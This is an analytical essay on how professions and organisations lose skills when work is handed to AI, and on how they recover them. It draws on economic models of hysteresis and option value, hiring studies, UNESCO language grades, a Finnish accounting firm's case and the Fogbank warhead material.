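Recovery takes longer still if too few people remain to teach. Suppose a profession needs 27 practitioners and each one can train two beginners in three years. If nine are left, they can train the missing 18 in three years. If only one is left, the profession grows from one to three, then nine, then 27, which takes nine years. If nobody is left, beginners have to learn from books, recordings and trial and error, and it is hard to say how long that would take. A real profession would probably recover more slowly than in this example, because some teachers would retire and teachers would have other work to do.

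### When going back costs too much

A skill can also stay lost when there are enough time and teachers to restore it, because nobody is willing to pay for that. Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause hysteresis. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, shows how it arises when a decision is costly to reverse and the future is uncertain. The best choice is then to leave things as they are across a range of conditions, so a temporary change can have a permanent effect. The range can be wide even when reversing the decision costs little.

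A hypothetical publisher spends 1 million a year on its translation department. It closes the department when an AI service offers to do the work for 600,000. Later the service's price rises to 1.2 million. The publisher would have kept its translators at that price, but hiring and training a new team would cost 2 million and save only 200,000 a year, so recovering the money would take ten years. To recover it in about three years, the AI's price would have to reach 1.7 million. Even then, the publisher might wait in case the price falls again.

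Hysteresis can also delay the adoption of AI. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms often wait until an investment is well above break-even before making it, and that they stay in business for long periods at a loss. A publisher with a good translation team may therefore keep it for some time after AI becomes cheaper. But once the publisher has disbanded the team, it may be just as slow to rebuild it.

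Returning is also harder if the publisher has signed a five-year contract or its customers now expect same-day translations. Frimpong calls this path dependency, meaning that workflows and expectations adapt to the AI until the old way of working no longer fits. Even so, staying with AI may be the publisher's best choice if it bears all the consequences, and the translators may be working elsewhere. The loss becomes a problem when every publisher makes the same choice, or when a failure harms someone else.

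### Competition and gradual disempowerment

An organisation that wants to keep a skill may be unable to afford it when competitors save money by letting theirs lapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI decide more, until few of the cautious ones are left. People's ordinary incentives are enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power.

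Training may decline before AI can do the work, a process that Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over translation, publishers have less reason to train translators and students have less reason to study it. The resulting shortage gives publishers another reason to use AI. Governments may also invest less in training, because a state that collects most of its tax from AI profits depends less on a skilled population. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making the trend harder to resist. They conclude that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence over the economy, culture and government.

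Influence is different from skill. A country could have excellent doctors who have little say in how its hospitals run, or voters who have forgotten arithmetic but still control the budget. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also an argument about where incentives lead, and it doesn't measure how far any society has gone in that direction. Its main use here is to explain why an organisation might give up a skill it knows it may need.

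In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out the forces that would slow the trend. People organise, strike, vote and change their minds, so events could branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect the pressures on companies, culture and governments to weaken it. Jedlička does list lock-in among the social processes to expect, so he doesn't deny that some changes could be hard to undo.

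At least two forces could plausibly counter the loss of skills. One is pay. If few people can translate without AI, they may be able to charge more, which would attract students. But this works only if customers want unaided translation before the AI fails, since people can't earn a living from a skill that is paid for only in emergencies. The other force is licensing, which may be more dependable. If every airline must employ pilots who can pass a test of hand-flying, no airline gains an advantage over its domestic rivals by skipping practice. Foreign competitors under looser rules could still undercut them, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues think such measures need international agreement.

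Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Students could cause a shortage of translators in the same way, by wrongly assuming that the job has no future. A bank run can end within days if confidence returns, but a shortage of translators would last for years after students changed their minds, because new translators would still have to train.

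### What a reserve of skilled people is worth

Keeping people in practice costs money every year, while the benefit may never be visible. In an invented example, a company pays 2 million a year for a team that can do a critical task without AI. Each year there is a 1% chance of an AI failure that would cost 500 million without the team and nothing with it. On average, the team prevents a loss of 5 million a year (1% of 500 million), which is more than the 2 million it costs.

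The result depends on all three figures. If the chance of failure is below 0.4% a year, or if the team would prevent less than 40% of the loss, the team is not worth its cost. The result also changes if the company would bear only 100 million of the loss and its customers the other 400 million. The team is then worth only 1 million a year to the company, which would close it. The loss of skill could then be practically irreversible because the customers, who would benefit most from keeping the team, don't decide whether to pay for it.

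So far this is the logic of ordinary insurance, but the company has a further reason to keep the team if it expects to learn more about the risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked this out separately for environmental decisions. Henry considered a ring road through public forests around Paris. If planners wait, they can still build the road later, but if they cut down the forest and then discover how valuable it was, they can't get it back. Planners who compare only the expected benefits will therefore destroy forests too readily. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, or often quasi-option value in the environmental literature.

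Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its yearly risk of failure is 1%, and a 70% chance that its AI is so well protected that there is no risk. On average the team now prevents a loss of only 1.5 million a year (30% of 5 million) and still costs 2 million. But suppose also that a year of testing would show which is true, that the company would need the team for at most ten years after that, and that it could never rebuild the team after closing it. Ignoring interest, its choices compare as follows.

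| Choice | Average result over 11 years |
|---|---|
| Close the team now | 0 |
| Keep the team throughout, whatever the tests show | Loss of 5.5 million |
| Keep the team for a year, then decide | Gain of 8.5 million |

Keeping the team for the first year costs an average of 500,000 more than it saves. There is then a 30% chance that the tests reveal a real risk, in which case the team is worth a net 3 million in each of the next ten years. The expected value of keeping the team is therefore 8.5 million (30% of 30 million, minus the 500,000), though a company that looked only at averages would have closed it on the first day.

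The gain from delay comes entirely from learning. As OECD notes, delay achieves nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved, and a year without tests would cost the company 500,000. Waiting to see whether the AI fails is a poor test, because a failure with a 1% yearly chance will probably not happen that year. To learn more, the company would have to test its backups, study failures elsewhere or hold AI-off drills, in which staff do the work without AI and someone measures the results.

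The value of waiting also depends on how hard it would be to rebuild the team. If the company could rebuild it immediately for 10 million, waiting would be worth only 2.5 million more than closing the team now and rebuilding it if the tests revealed a risk. If rebuilding cost less than about 1.7 million, the company should close the team now. This is why it matters how quickly people relearn.

None of this requires the company to be unusually cautious. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) shows that option value exists even for someone who cares only about average results. He also proves that it is equivalent to the value of postponing an investment, as defined in the theory Dixit developed with Robert Pindyck. The reasoning that favours keeping a team therefore also explains why a company would hesitate to rebuild one after closing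 it.

The size of option value in practice is less clear. The OECD found few estimates, even for the environment. One study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that valuing the forests properly mattered considerably more. By analogy, a company might do better to start with a good estimate of what a failure would cost than with a sophisticated calculation of option value.

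### Why many losses may be harmless

Many skills are not worth keeping in reserve. If nobody will need a skill again, it doesn't matter how long it would take to recover. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, note that people have always handed memory and calculation to tools such as writing and computers, and that this often reorganised mental work rather than causing a decline. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons mostly did no worse at pencil-and-paper maths.

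Measuring people without their tools can also be arbitrary. Few people would judge an accountant by the work she can do without paper. A hospital prepares for a power cut by buying a generator, which is cheaper and safer than training surgeons to operate without electricity. The best backup for an AI system may likewise be another AI system. Suppose the company in the example adds a second supplier, each supplier has a 1% chance of a long failure in any year, and the two fail independently. The chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. Even if every such year brought the full loss of 500 million, the average loss would fall to 50,000 a year, and a human team costing 2 million would not be worth the money.

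Practice also takes time from other work. A lawyer who no longer drafts routine contracts can spend those hours with clients. If AI helps doctors find growths they would otherwise miss, asking them to practise without it on real patients could harm some of those patients now to prevent a failure that might never happen.

AI might make lost skills easier to recover. A chatbot's hints have already helped people learn maths. If an AI tutor could cut a two-year recovery to six months, any function that an organisation can go without for a year would become recoverable. Organisations could then let many more skills fade and restore the few they turned out to need.

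### Replies to the harmless view

The argument for a second AI supplier depends on the two suppliers failing independently. If both rent the same data centres or rely on the same software, one fault could stop them together. If they always failed together, the chance of losing both would still be 1% and the human team would again be worth 5 million a year. A shared failure could also defeat plans to hire help. If a hundred publishers each plan to call the same 20 freelance translators, the plan works only when few publishers call at once.

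There is some evidence that AI systems can fail at the same time, but not that such failures last long. The September failure of four major chatbots ended within hours, and Italy's longer ban removed only ChatGPT. A company can protect itself against many outages by running a model on its own computers, though this wouldn't help if regulators banned that kind of system or if every available model made the same dangerous mistake. The case for keeping people who can do the work without AI is therefore strongest where a long, shared failure is plausible and the work can't wait.

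Some people need their own skill even when the AI is working. A doctor is answerable for each diagnosis she signs, so even a temporary loss of her ability to judge it is unsafe. Gutoreva and colleagues think generative AI differs from earlier tools because it weighs evidence and recommends actions as well as storing or calculating things. People who habitually defer to it might lose the judgement they need to check it, and regaining that judgement could become impractical. They make this case in a position paper, without studying people who have reached that point, and they blame badly organised delegation more than the loss of skill itself.

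People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves, which makes this less serious. An editor can spot a dull chapter without being able to write a novel, and someone who reviews AI drafts every day gets some practice at reviewing. But the programmers who learned Trio with AI were furthest behind at finding bugs. This doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose the ability.

Another solution is to change who is answerable. Doctors don't check the chemistry of every blood test, because laboratories can measure the accuracy of their machines. AI makers could likewise accept responsibility for work that has a clear right answer. This would be much harder for legal advice, where a bad recommendation may not come to light for years. Frimpong also warns that when a system fails, responsibility is often split among suppliers, developers and managers, and that organisations may avoid assigning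 it for fear of legal trouble.

AI tutors are a poor emergency plan if they fail along with the AI whose work people must take over. To avoid this, an organisation could keep a tutor on its own computers or begin retraining while everything still works. But if it has withdrawn an AI system because of its errors, a tutor built on the same model may teach staff the same errors. If a function can be interrupted for only a week, even a good tutor would help little, because people would still need time to practise. The experiments with chatbot hints covered school maths, so they are weak evidence of how much faster a professional could recover a skill that took years to learn.

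## What happens when beginners stop learning the work

If AI leads a profession to train too few beginners, the profession will run short of skilled people as its experts retire, even if current practitioners keep all their skills. How long it has to act depends on how many people leave and how many qualify each year.

### Counting down to a shortage

In an invented example, 40 engineers in a small country can assess the safety of a dam without AI, and the country needs 15 of them. Each year three retire and one newcomer qualifies, so the number falls by two a year:

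years until shortage = (people able − people needed) ÷ (leavers per year − qualifiers per year)

The country will be down to the 15 engineers it needs after (40 − 15) ÷ (3 − 1), or 12.5 years. If training takes five years, it has to start taking on more trainees by year 7.5, when it still has 25 engineers, ten more than it needs.

If the country raises its intake to three trainees a year at year 7.5, the number of engineers levels off at 15. If it waits until year 10, the number drops to 10 before the first extra trainees qualify, and three a year would only keep it there. Taking on five a year from year 10 would bring it back to 15 by year 17.5, after a five-year shortage.

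The deadline is earlier because experts have limited time to teach. Training takes five years, so the country needs 15 trainees at any one time for three to qualify every year. Fifteen engineers are just enough if each can supervise one trainee, but the country needs 30 if each trainee takes two engineers to supervise. In that case, the country would have to start training more people today, because the number of engineers will fall to 30 in five years, just as the first extra trainees qualify.

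These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If one engineer a year put off retiring, so that two left instead of three, the shortage would come after 25 years instead of 12.5. Retirements can also cluster, because people hired in the same boom reach retirement age at about the same time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI could cause a similar delayed loss across whole industries. It draws a parallel with ageing computer systems, whose owners have repeatedly run short of people who understood them. The paper's case is conceptual, and it doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

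### Evidence on entry-level hiring

The most detailed figures come from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

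This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early signs, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. They estimate that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has dropped 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth since its peak in 2020, and that 13 of those points reversed the boom. Exposed jobs also tend to require a degree. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, from 18 points to 9. That adjustment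 may remove the effect of an unrelated problem, such as disrupted schooling, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

A bigger worry is that the decline looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The payroll sample contains few small firms, so it may exaggerate the national decline.

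Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changed the estimate, but that sensitivity was measured before 2020 and may miss how the latest rises affected office work. Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and falling employment, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it accounts for little.

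*You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses government records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries and states most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It also finds that reduced hiring was the main cause. Hiring dropped immediately, which is surprisingly fast if employers first had to try the technology and reorganise their work around it. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but the speed also suggests that something besides AI contributed.

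Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't should give a clearer answer. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum did this in 2025 with data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, counting a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI. According to AI World's summary, junior hiring in adopting firms slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors for other reasons. The slowdown also began within months of ChatGPT's release, which raises the same doubt about timing.

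*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as one would expect from comparing them with other firms. The drop in contracts ending partly offsets the effect of reduced hiring on the supply of experts, because a profession whose members stay longer needs fewer replacements each year.

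Studies from Canada and Norway give reason to doubt that AI is hurting young workers' job prospects. Statistics Canada found that young people may be struggling to find work, but not necessarily because of AI (CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a Head Topics report on the same study. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, so any harm to young workers should have shown up there early. Researchers using three different methods found no evidence that AI had made young workers there particularly vulnerable (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026).

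Together, the studies are good evidence that employers in the United States and France have cut back on hiring young people for jobs AI can do. They don't establish how much of the cut is due to AI, and the Canadian and Norwegian results suggest that heavy use of AI doesn't always reduce hiring of young people.

### Why fewer junior posts may not mean fewer experts

Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the supply of experts might shrink slowly. Suppose three dam engineers qualify each year, enough to replace the three who retire, and the number qualifying then falls by 19%. The country would lose about 0.57 engineers a year and run short after 44 years. Hiring has probably fallen by more than employment, which changes gradually, so the shortage may come sooner. But the drop from three qualifiers to one in the original example is far larger than any drop in the payroll data.

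Many people in junior jobs were never going to become experts. If a law firm hires ten trainees a year and one eventually becomes a partner, it could hire eight and still get a partner. But the firm may not know in advance which two it can do without.

People who miss out on a first job at 23 may still start at 27, or learn at a small firm that the payroll sample barely covers. Those who do get hired may learn more than their predecessors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some managers read about standardised entry-level tasks and others about tasks requiring judgement and independent problem-solving. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. If employers act on such preferences, the remaining junior posts will involve harder work from the first day. Beginners might learn faster that way, or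 they might struggle without the easy tasks that used to come first.

Employers could also make checking AI's work the new entry-level job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call-centre career in which people start by answering calls, move on to calls that others can't resolve, and then evaluate quality and design the AI's conversations. They would practise largely on AI output. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay to redesign careers this way or will simply hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior people elsewhere.

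The number of junior jobs can also understate the loss of skill. A firm may hire as many beginners as ever, but if they learn as little as the programmers who let a chatbot write their Trio code, few of them may become experts. None of these employment studies counted how many people reach an acceptable standard without AI each year, which is necessary to tell whether a profession is replacing its experts.

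### Who pays for training, and who provides it

Economists have modeled how AI could interrupt the passing on of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully write down and that beginners pick up by working beside someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites some direct evidence that working side by side matters, from a study by Emanuel and colleagues of engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

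Training of this kind is expensive, and employers worry that a rival will hire the person they have trained. Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that firms have usually solved this by having trainees do routine work that pays for their training. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts almost for free, the firm loses most of the income that paid for the associate's training.

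But AI can also make a fully trained lawyer more productive, which gives the firm more reason to train one. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare these effects with a ratio:

expertise leverage = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

They prove that if this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a novice who can only just beat the AI produces work worth 100 an hour, and a trained lawyer using AI produces 300. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If better AI raises the novice's output to 150 but the lawyer's only to 330, the ratio falls to 2.2, and training is no longer guaranteed to be as profitable as before. Firms might still train people at that point, but training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it collapse.

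Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) points out that a firm could estimate this ratio by tracking what its best-trained people produce with AI and what AI produces alone. The article also discusses remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could teach people enough that they start out ahead of the AI. Each moves the cost of training to someone else, and nobody has yet tried them on a scale that would test the model.

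In Ide's model, know-how can deteriorate even if every beginner finds a job. People spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill, so an outstanding expert who trains two novices leaves two outstanding successors. The weakest experts can't afford to hire anyone, so they pass nothing on. When machines take over part of the work, the best experts need fewer novices each. The novices they would have hired work for less skilled experts instead, learn less, and later become weaker teachers.

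The model gives a simple formula for long-run growth:

growth factor per generation = (novices per expert)^θ

θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the most skilled experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide illustrates the model with 1.7 novices per expert and a θ of 0.5, which gives a growth factor of about 1.30, or 30% growth per generation. If automation cut the number of novices per expert to 1.5, growth would slow to about 22%. Output would still jump when the automation was introduced, so the early results would look like a success.

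The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much time that they can run more projects and take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but says nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotes of graduates joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them. The baseline model also makes learning depend entirely on the mentor, but a keen trainee at an ordinary firm can learn a good deal from books, mistakes and AI.

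*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a different route, in which juniors use AI on the tasks that would have taught them. In its main scenario for 2035, juniors develop into seniors at 36% of the full rate. For the dam engineers, that would mean roughly one newcomer qualifying each year instead of three. If juniors used no AI, the rate would be 98%, so nearly all the damage in this model comes from juniors' own use of AI rather than from AI having taken over tasks that nobody practises any more.

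The same model includes a remedy, which is to reserve for unaided juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't yet cover. This raises the rate to 59%, but it shortens the time a firm would need to rebuild its capability only from 9 years to 8.3. The firm also has to accept visibly worse results on 4% of its work every year. Because the model's learning rates are assumed, these figures are a more reliable guide to what might matter than to how much. They do suggest that a firm weighing worse results every year against a slightly shorter rebuilding time might decide against protecting practice, even if its profession badly needed the trainees.

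### How people track dying languages and crafts

Linguists and craftspeople have been monitoring this kind of loss for years. In 2003, experts convened by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published nine factors for judging whether a language is endangered. The best known is whether older people are passing the language on, which the experts graded by the age of its remaining speakers.

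| Grade | Who speaks the language |
|---|---|
| Safe | People of all ages, including children |
| Unsafe | Only some children, or all children but only in limited settings |
| Definitively endangered | Mostly the parents' generation and older |
| Severely endangered | Mostly the grandparents' generation and older |
| Critically endangered | Very few people, of the great-grandparents' generation |
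| Extinct | Nobody |

The ages of a language's speakers give an earlier warning than their number. A language with 100,000 speakers, all over 50, is in more danger than one with 5,000 speakers of every age. The grades also show roughly who could still teach the language. Parents who speak it can start using it with their children at any time. Once only grandparents speak it, families have lost their usual teachers, even though the last speaker may not die for decades. The experts advised against relying on any one factor, and also considered the number of speakers, where people use the language, and how well linguists have documented it.

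A scale built around families can miss people who learn a language in other ways. UNESCO's 2009 atlas of endangered languages listed Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, as extinct because Ned Maddrell, usually considered its last native speaker, had died in 1974. But enthusiasts had learned Manx from the last native speakers and from recordings, and a primary school was teaching in it. Pupils wrote to UNESCO in Manx to ask what language they were writing in, and UNESCO changed the listing to critically endangered.

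The charity Heritage Crafts has published a Red List of British crafts since 2017. It assesses whether enough skilled people remain to teach the next generation, and gathers figures on how many people practise each craft and how many are training. A craft counts as endangered if it still has enough people to pass it on but faces serious threats, such as ageing makers or a shrinking market. It counts as critically endangered if it is at serious risk of dying out, for example because there is little training or no way to pass on the skills. A craft is extinct if nobody in Britain has practised it recently.

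The first Red List classed the making of sieves and riddles (coarse sieves for soil or grain) as extinct. Steve Overthrow then took up the craft, and the next edition moved it to critically endangered. As with Manx, the skill was recovered only because someone wanted it enough to learn it without an ordinary apprenticeship. Reviving sieve making took one such person and had no deadline, but a country short of ten dam engineers would need ten, probably quickly.

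Counting trainees is a less reliable way to tell whether people are learning a skill in professions that use AI than in crafts. Someone learning to weave sieves has to weave them, so a trainee on the list is almost certainly practising the skill, but a trainee lawyer may spend five years approving AI drafts. A similar register for professional work would have to record the ages of people who had recently passed a test without AI, and how many beginners were passing it for the first time.

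## How organisations lose and rebuild the ability to do a task

An organisation can lose the ability to do a task even if its staff would still pass a test of it without AI. Suppose the insurance company in the earlier example had 100 assessors who each settled 20 claims a day, for a total of 2,000. With AI, each settles 35, so 58 people can do the same work, and the company lets the other 42 go. If the AI fails, those 58 can settle only 1,160 claims a day by hand, even if none of them has lost any skill. If they have also become slower and settle only 14 each, the total is 812. About 70% of the shortfall from 2,000 then comes from having fewer people, which retraining wouldn't fix.

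The assessors also need procedures that match the current rules, records of past claims, forms or software for working by hand, and suppliers such as doctors who give second opinions on injuries. They rely on some tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which repair bills look inflated. Somebody has to be able to judge their work, or the company won't know whether its manual service is acceptable. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as keeping their routines in a collective memory that "often endures but is sometimes lost".

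### An accounting firm that dropped its software

The fullest account of such a loss is about a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

Accountants spread the cost of a long-lasting purchase, such as a machine, over several years, which they call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's own accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Someone has to track the difference, or it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace.

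The company's accountants used to do much of this by hand. Then the company bought specialised software that calculated both amounts, filled in the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. One accountant recalled copying and pasting those answers. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but largely stopped checking them.

Managers had taken some precautions. They made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, and the software had a help function that explained its calculations. But the others did not have to attend outside training and rarely opened the help function. One of them often stopped listening during internal training, expecting the software to handle any change in the law.

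In 2015 the company replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify its IT. The new system had no special functions for this work, so the accountants had to do it in spreadsheets. They had asked for certain features beforehand but couldn't list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software did. One feature the company left out as a "luxury" turned out to be the step that allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

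Nobody carried out the missing step. According to the 2023 paper, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch. In the 2018 paper, one accountant says it took a year to notice, and the researchers report that two years of allocations were missing. Consultants from the old software's supplier traced the differences and corrected the reports. By then one client had asked how it could trust the company's figures.

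To relearn the work, the accountants compared their own calculations with old results, which they could still look up in the discontinued software. They copied the software's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out how it had calculated its figures. They also studied its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. The company ran workshops on example cases and sent them on chamber of commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. Neither paper reports the cost of the recovery, but one accountant who used to do this work as a side task now spent most of her time on it.

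This is good evidence that a company can lose an ability without noticing, but poor evidence of how quickly that happens. The 2018 paper says the company had used the software for over a decade, while the 2023 paper says seven years. The 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the company, and some took place five years after the switch. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after.

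One of the three people had never done this work without the software, so she had never learned the skill (never-skilling) rather than lost it. The missing allocations were also partly a failure of planning. A list of everything the old software did, drawn up with the supplier's help before the switch, might have prevented the error even if the accountants' skills had been no better.

The company still had some of the skill, because the director of the accounting centre knew the work well. She was surprised to find that the staff didn't. When she asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the employee said they came from the software's report.

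### How reliance fed on itself

To explain why nobody intervened, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapted a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". For example, someone who is always tired can sleep better or drink coffee. Coffee works right away, which makes it easier to put off fixing the sleep, so the person needs more coffee.

The accountants could make their tedious and difficult task easier by getting better at it, which would take time, or by giving it to the software, which helped immediately. Once they used the software and nothing went wrong, they had less reason to follow the calculations, keep up with tax law or check the results. As their skill faded, the task became harder to do by hand, so relying on the software became even more attractive.

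A second loop involved the managers. Because the software saved time and produced no visible errors, they saw no reason to insist on training, so the accountants practised even less. Both loops depended on the software being reliable. A tool that made frequent, obvious mistakes would have given people a reason to keep checking its work, which might have slowed the loss of skill.

The researchers think outside pressure can break the managers' loop, for example where society expects hospitals to keep their staff competent. In this company, the loops broke only once the software was gone. Managers then made training compulsory and expected each team to try to solve its own problems before asking its leader. They began automating the repetitive parts of the work again, this time hoping to keep the knowledge of how to do it. The accounting manager valued the regained know-how but said profit margins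 were too thin for staff to keep doing so much by hand.

The model fits the case well, which is expected because the researchers built it from that case. They then showed it to other accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work. This evidence makes the model plausible, but it doesn't show how strong each link is or how often companies follow this path. The designated expert seems to have kept up their knowledge through the same years, so relying on the software did not make the loss inevitable for everyone.

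### Measuring forgetting in aircraft factories

Economists have tried to put a number on what organisations forget, using aircraft factories because each plane takes less work as the factory gains experience. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and estimated that the company lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, or 39% a year. The calculation treats experience as a stock of planes built:

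experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + planes built this month

On this formula, a factory can lose experience even while it keeps working. If it builds four planes a month, its experience settles at 100 planes' worth, where it loses four planes' worth each month and gains four. If orders fall to one a month, its experience falls towards 25 and is halfway there after about 17 months. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per plane by 20%, the factory would eventually need about 56% more labour per plane than it did at four a month. By analogy, a company that keeps doing a tenth of its work without AI might still lose some of its ability, though a rate estimated for building planes can't be applied to office work.

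The 39% may be much too high. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler causes explain the rising costs at least as well. Two of them had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer. As Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they accounted for strikes, parts shortages, and the removal of parts from unfinished planes for airlines that urgently needed spares. Their model then closely matched the actual costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without including organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no direct data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure. Forgetting still seemed to matter there, but much less than earlier work had suggested.

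They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to their usual level. This suggests that short interruptions do little lasting harm, but the strikes were an easy test. Managers and supervisors stayed in practice by taking the strikers' places on the production line, and the strikers presumably came back to familiar jobs. A factory that lays off half its workforce for two years and then hires new people may have far more to relearn.

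Forgetting also occurs outside the aircraft industry. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a carmaker and finds that forgetting affected the gains from them. How much an organisation forgets probably depends on whether its knowledge is stored in equipment and written procedures or held by people who may leave.

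### Remaking a weapons material

In 2000 the US government began a programme to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. The work required a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that the government had made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, shows that little of the ability to make Fogbank remained. The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production plant was gone, and only a small pilot plant for making test quantities was left.

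The NNSA recognised the danger at the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of relearning, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency stopped funding the pilot plant's work in 2003 and resumed a reduced programme in 2004. It dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident that it could make the original again.

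In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches. It made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and factories, but completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost an extra $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice while they waited.

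Old records helped, but they were not enough. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article recounted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical documents but had to revise it because it worked differently from the old one in a way that mattered. People following a record can reproduce only what somebody wrote down, and the original makers may not have known which details were important.

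The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the difficulty of restarting a complex process from scratch, but admitted that retirements had made this harder. It said it had solved the problem with help from other parts of the nuclear programme and from private companies, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The Center argued that the auditors had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

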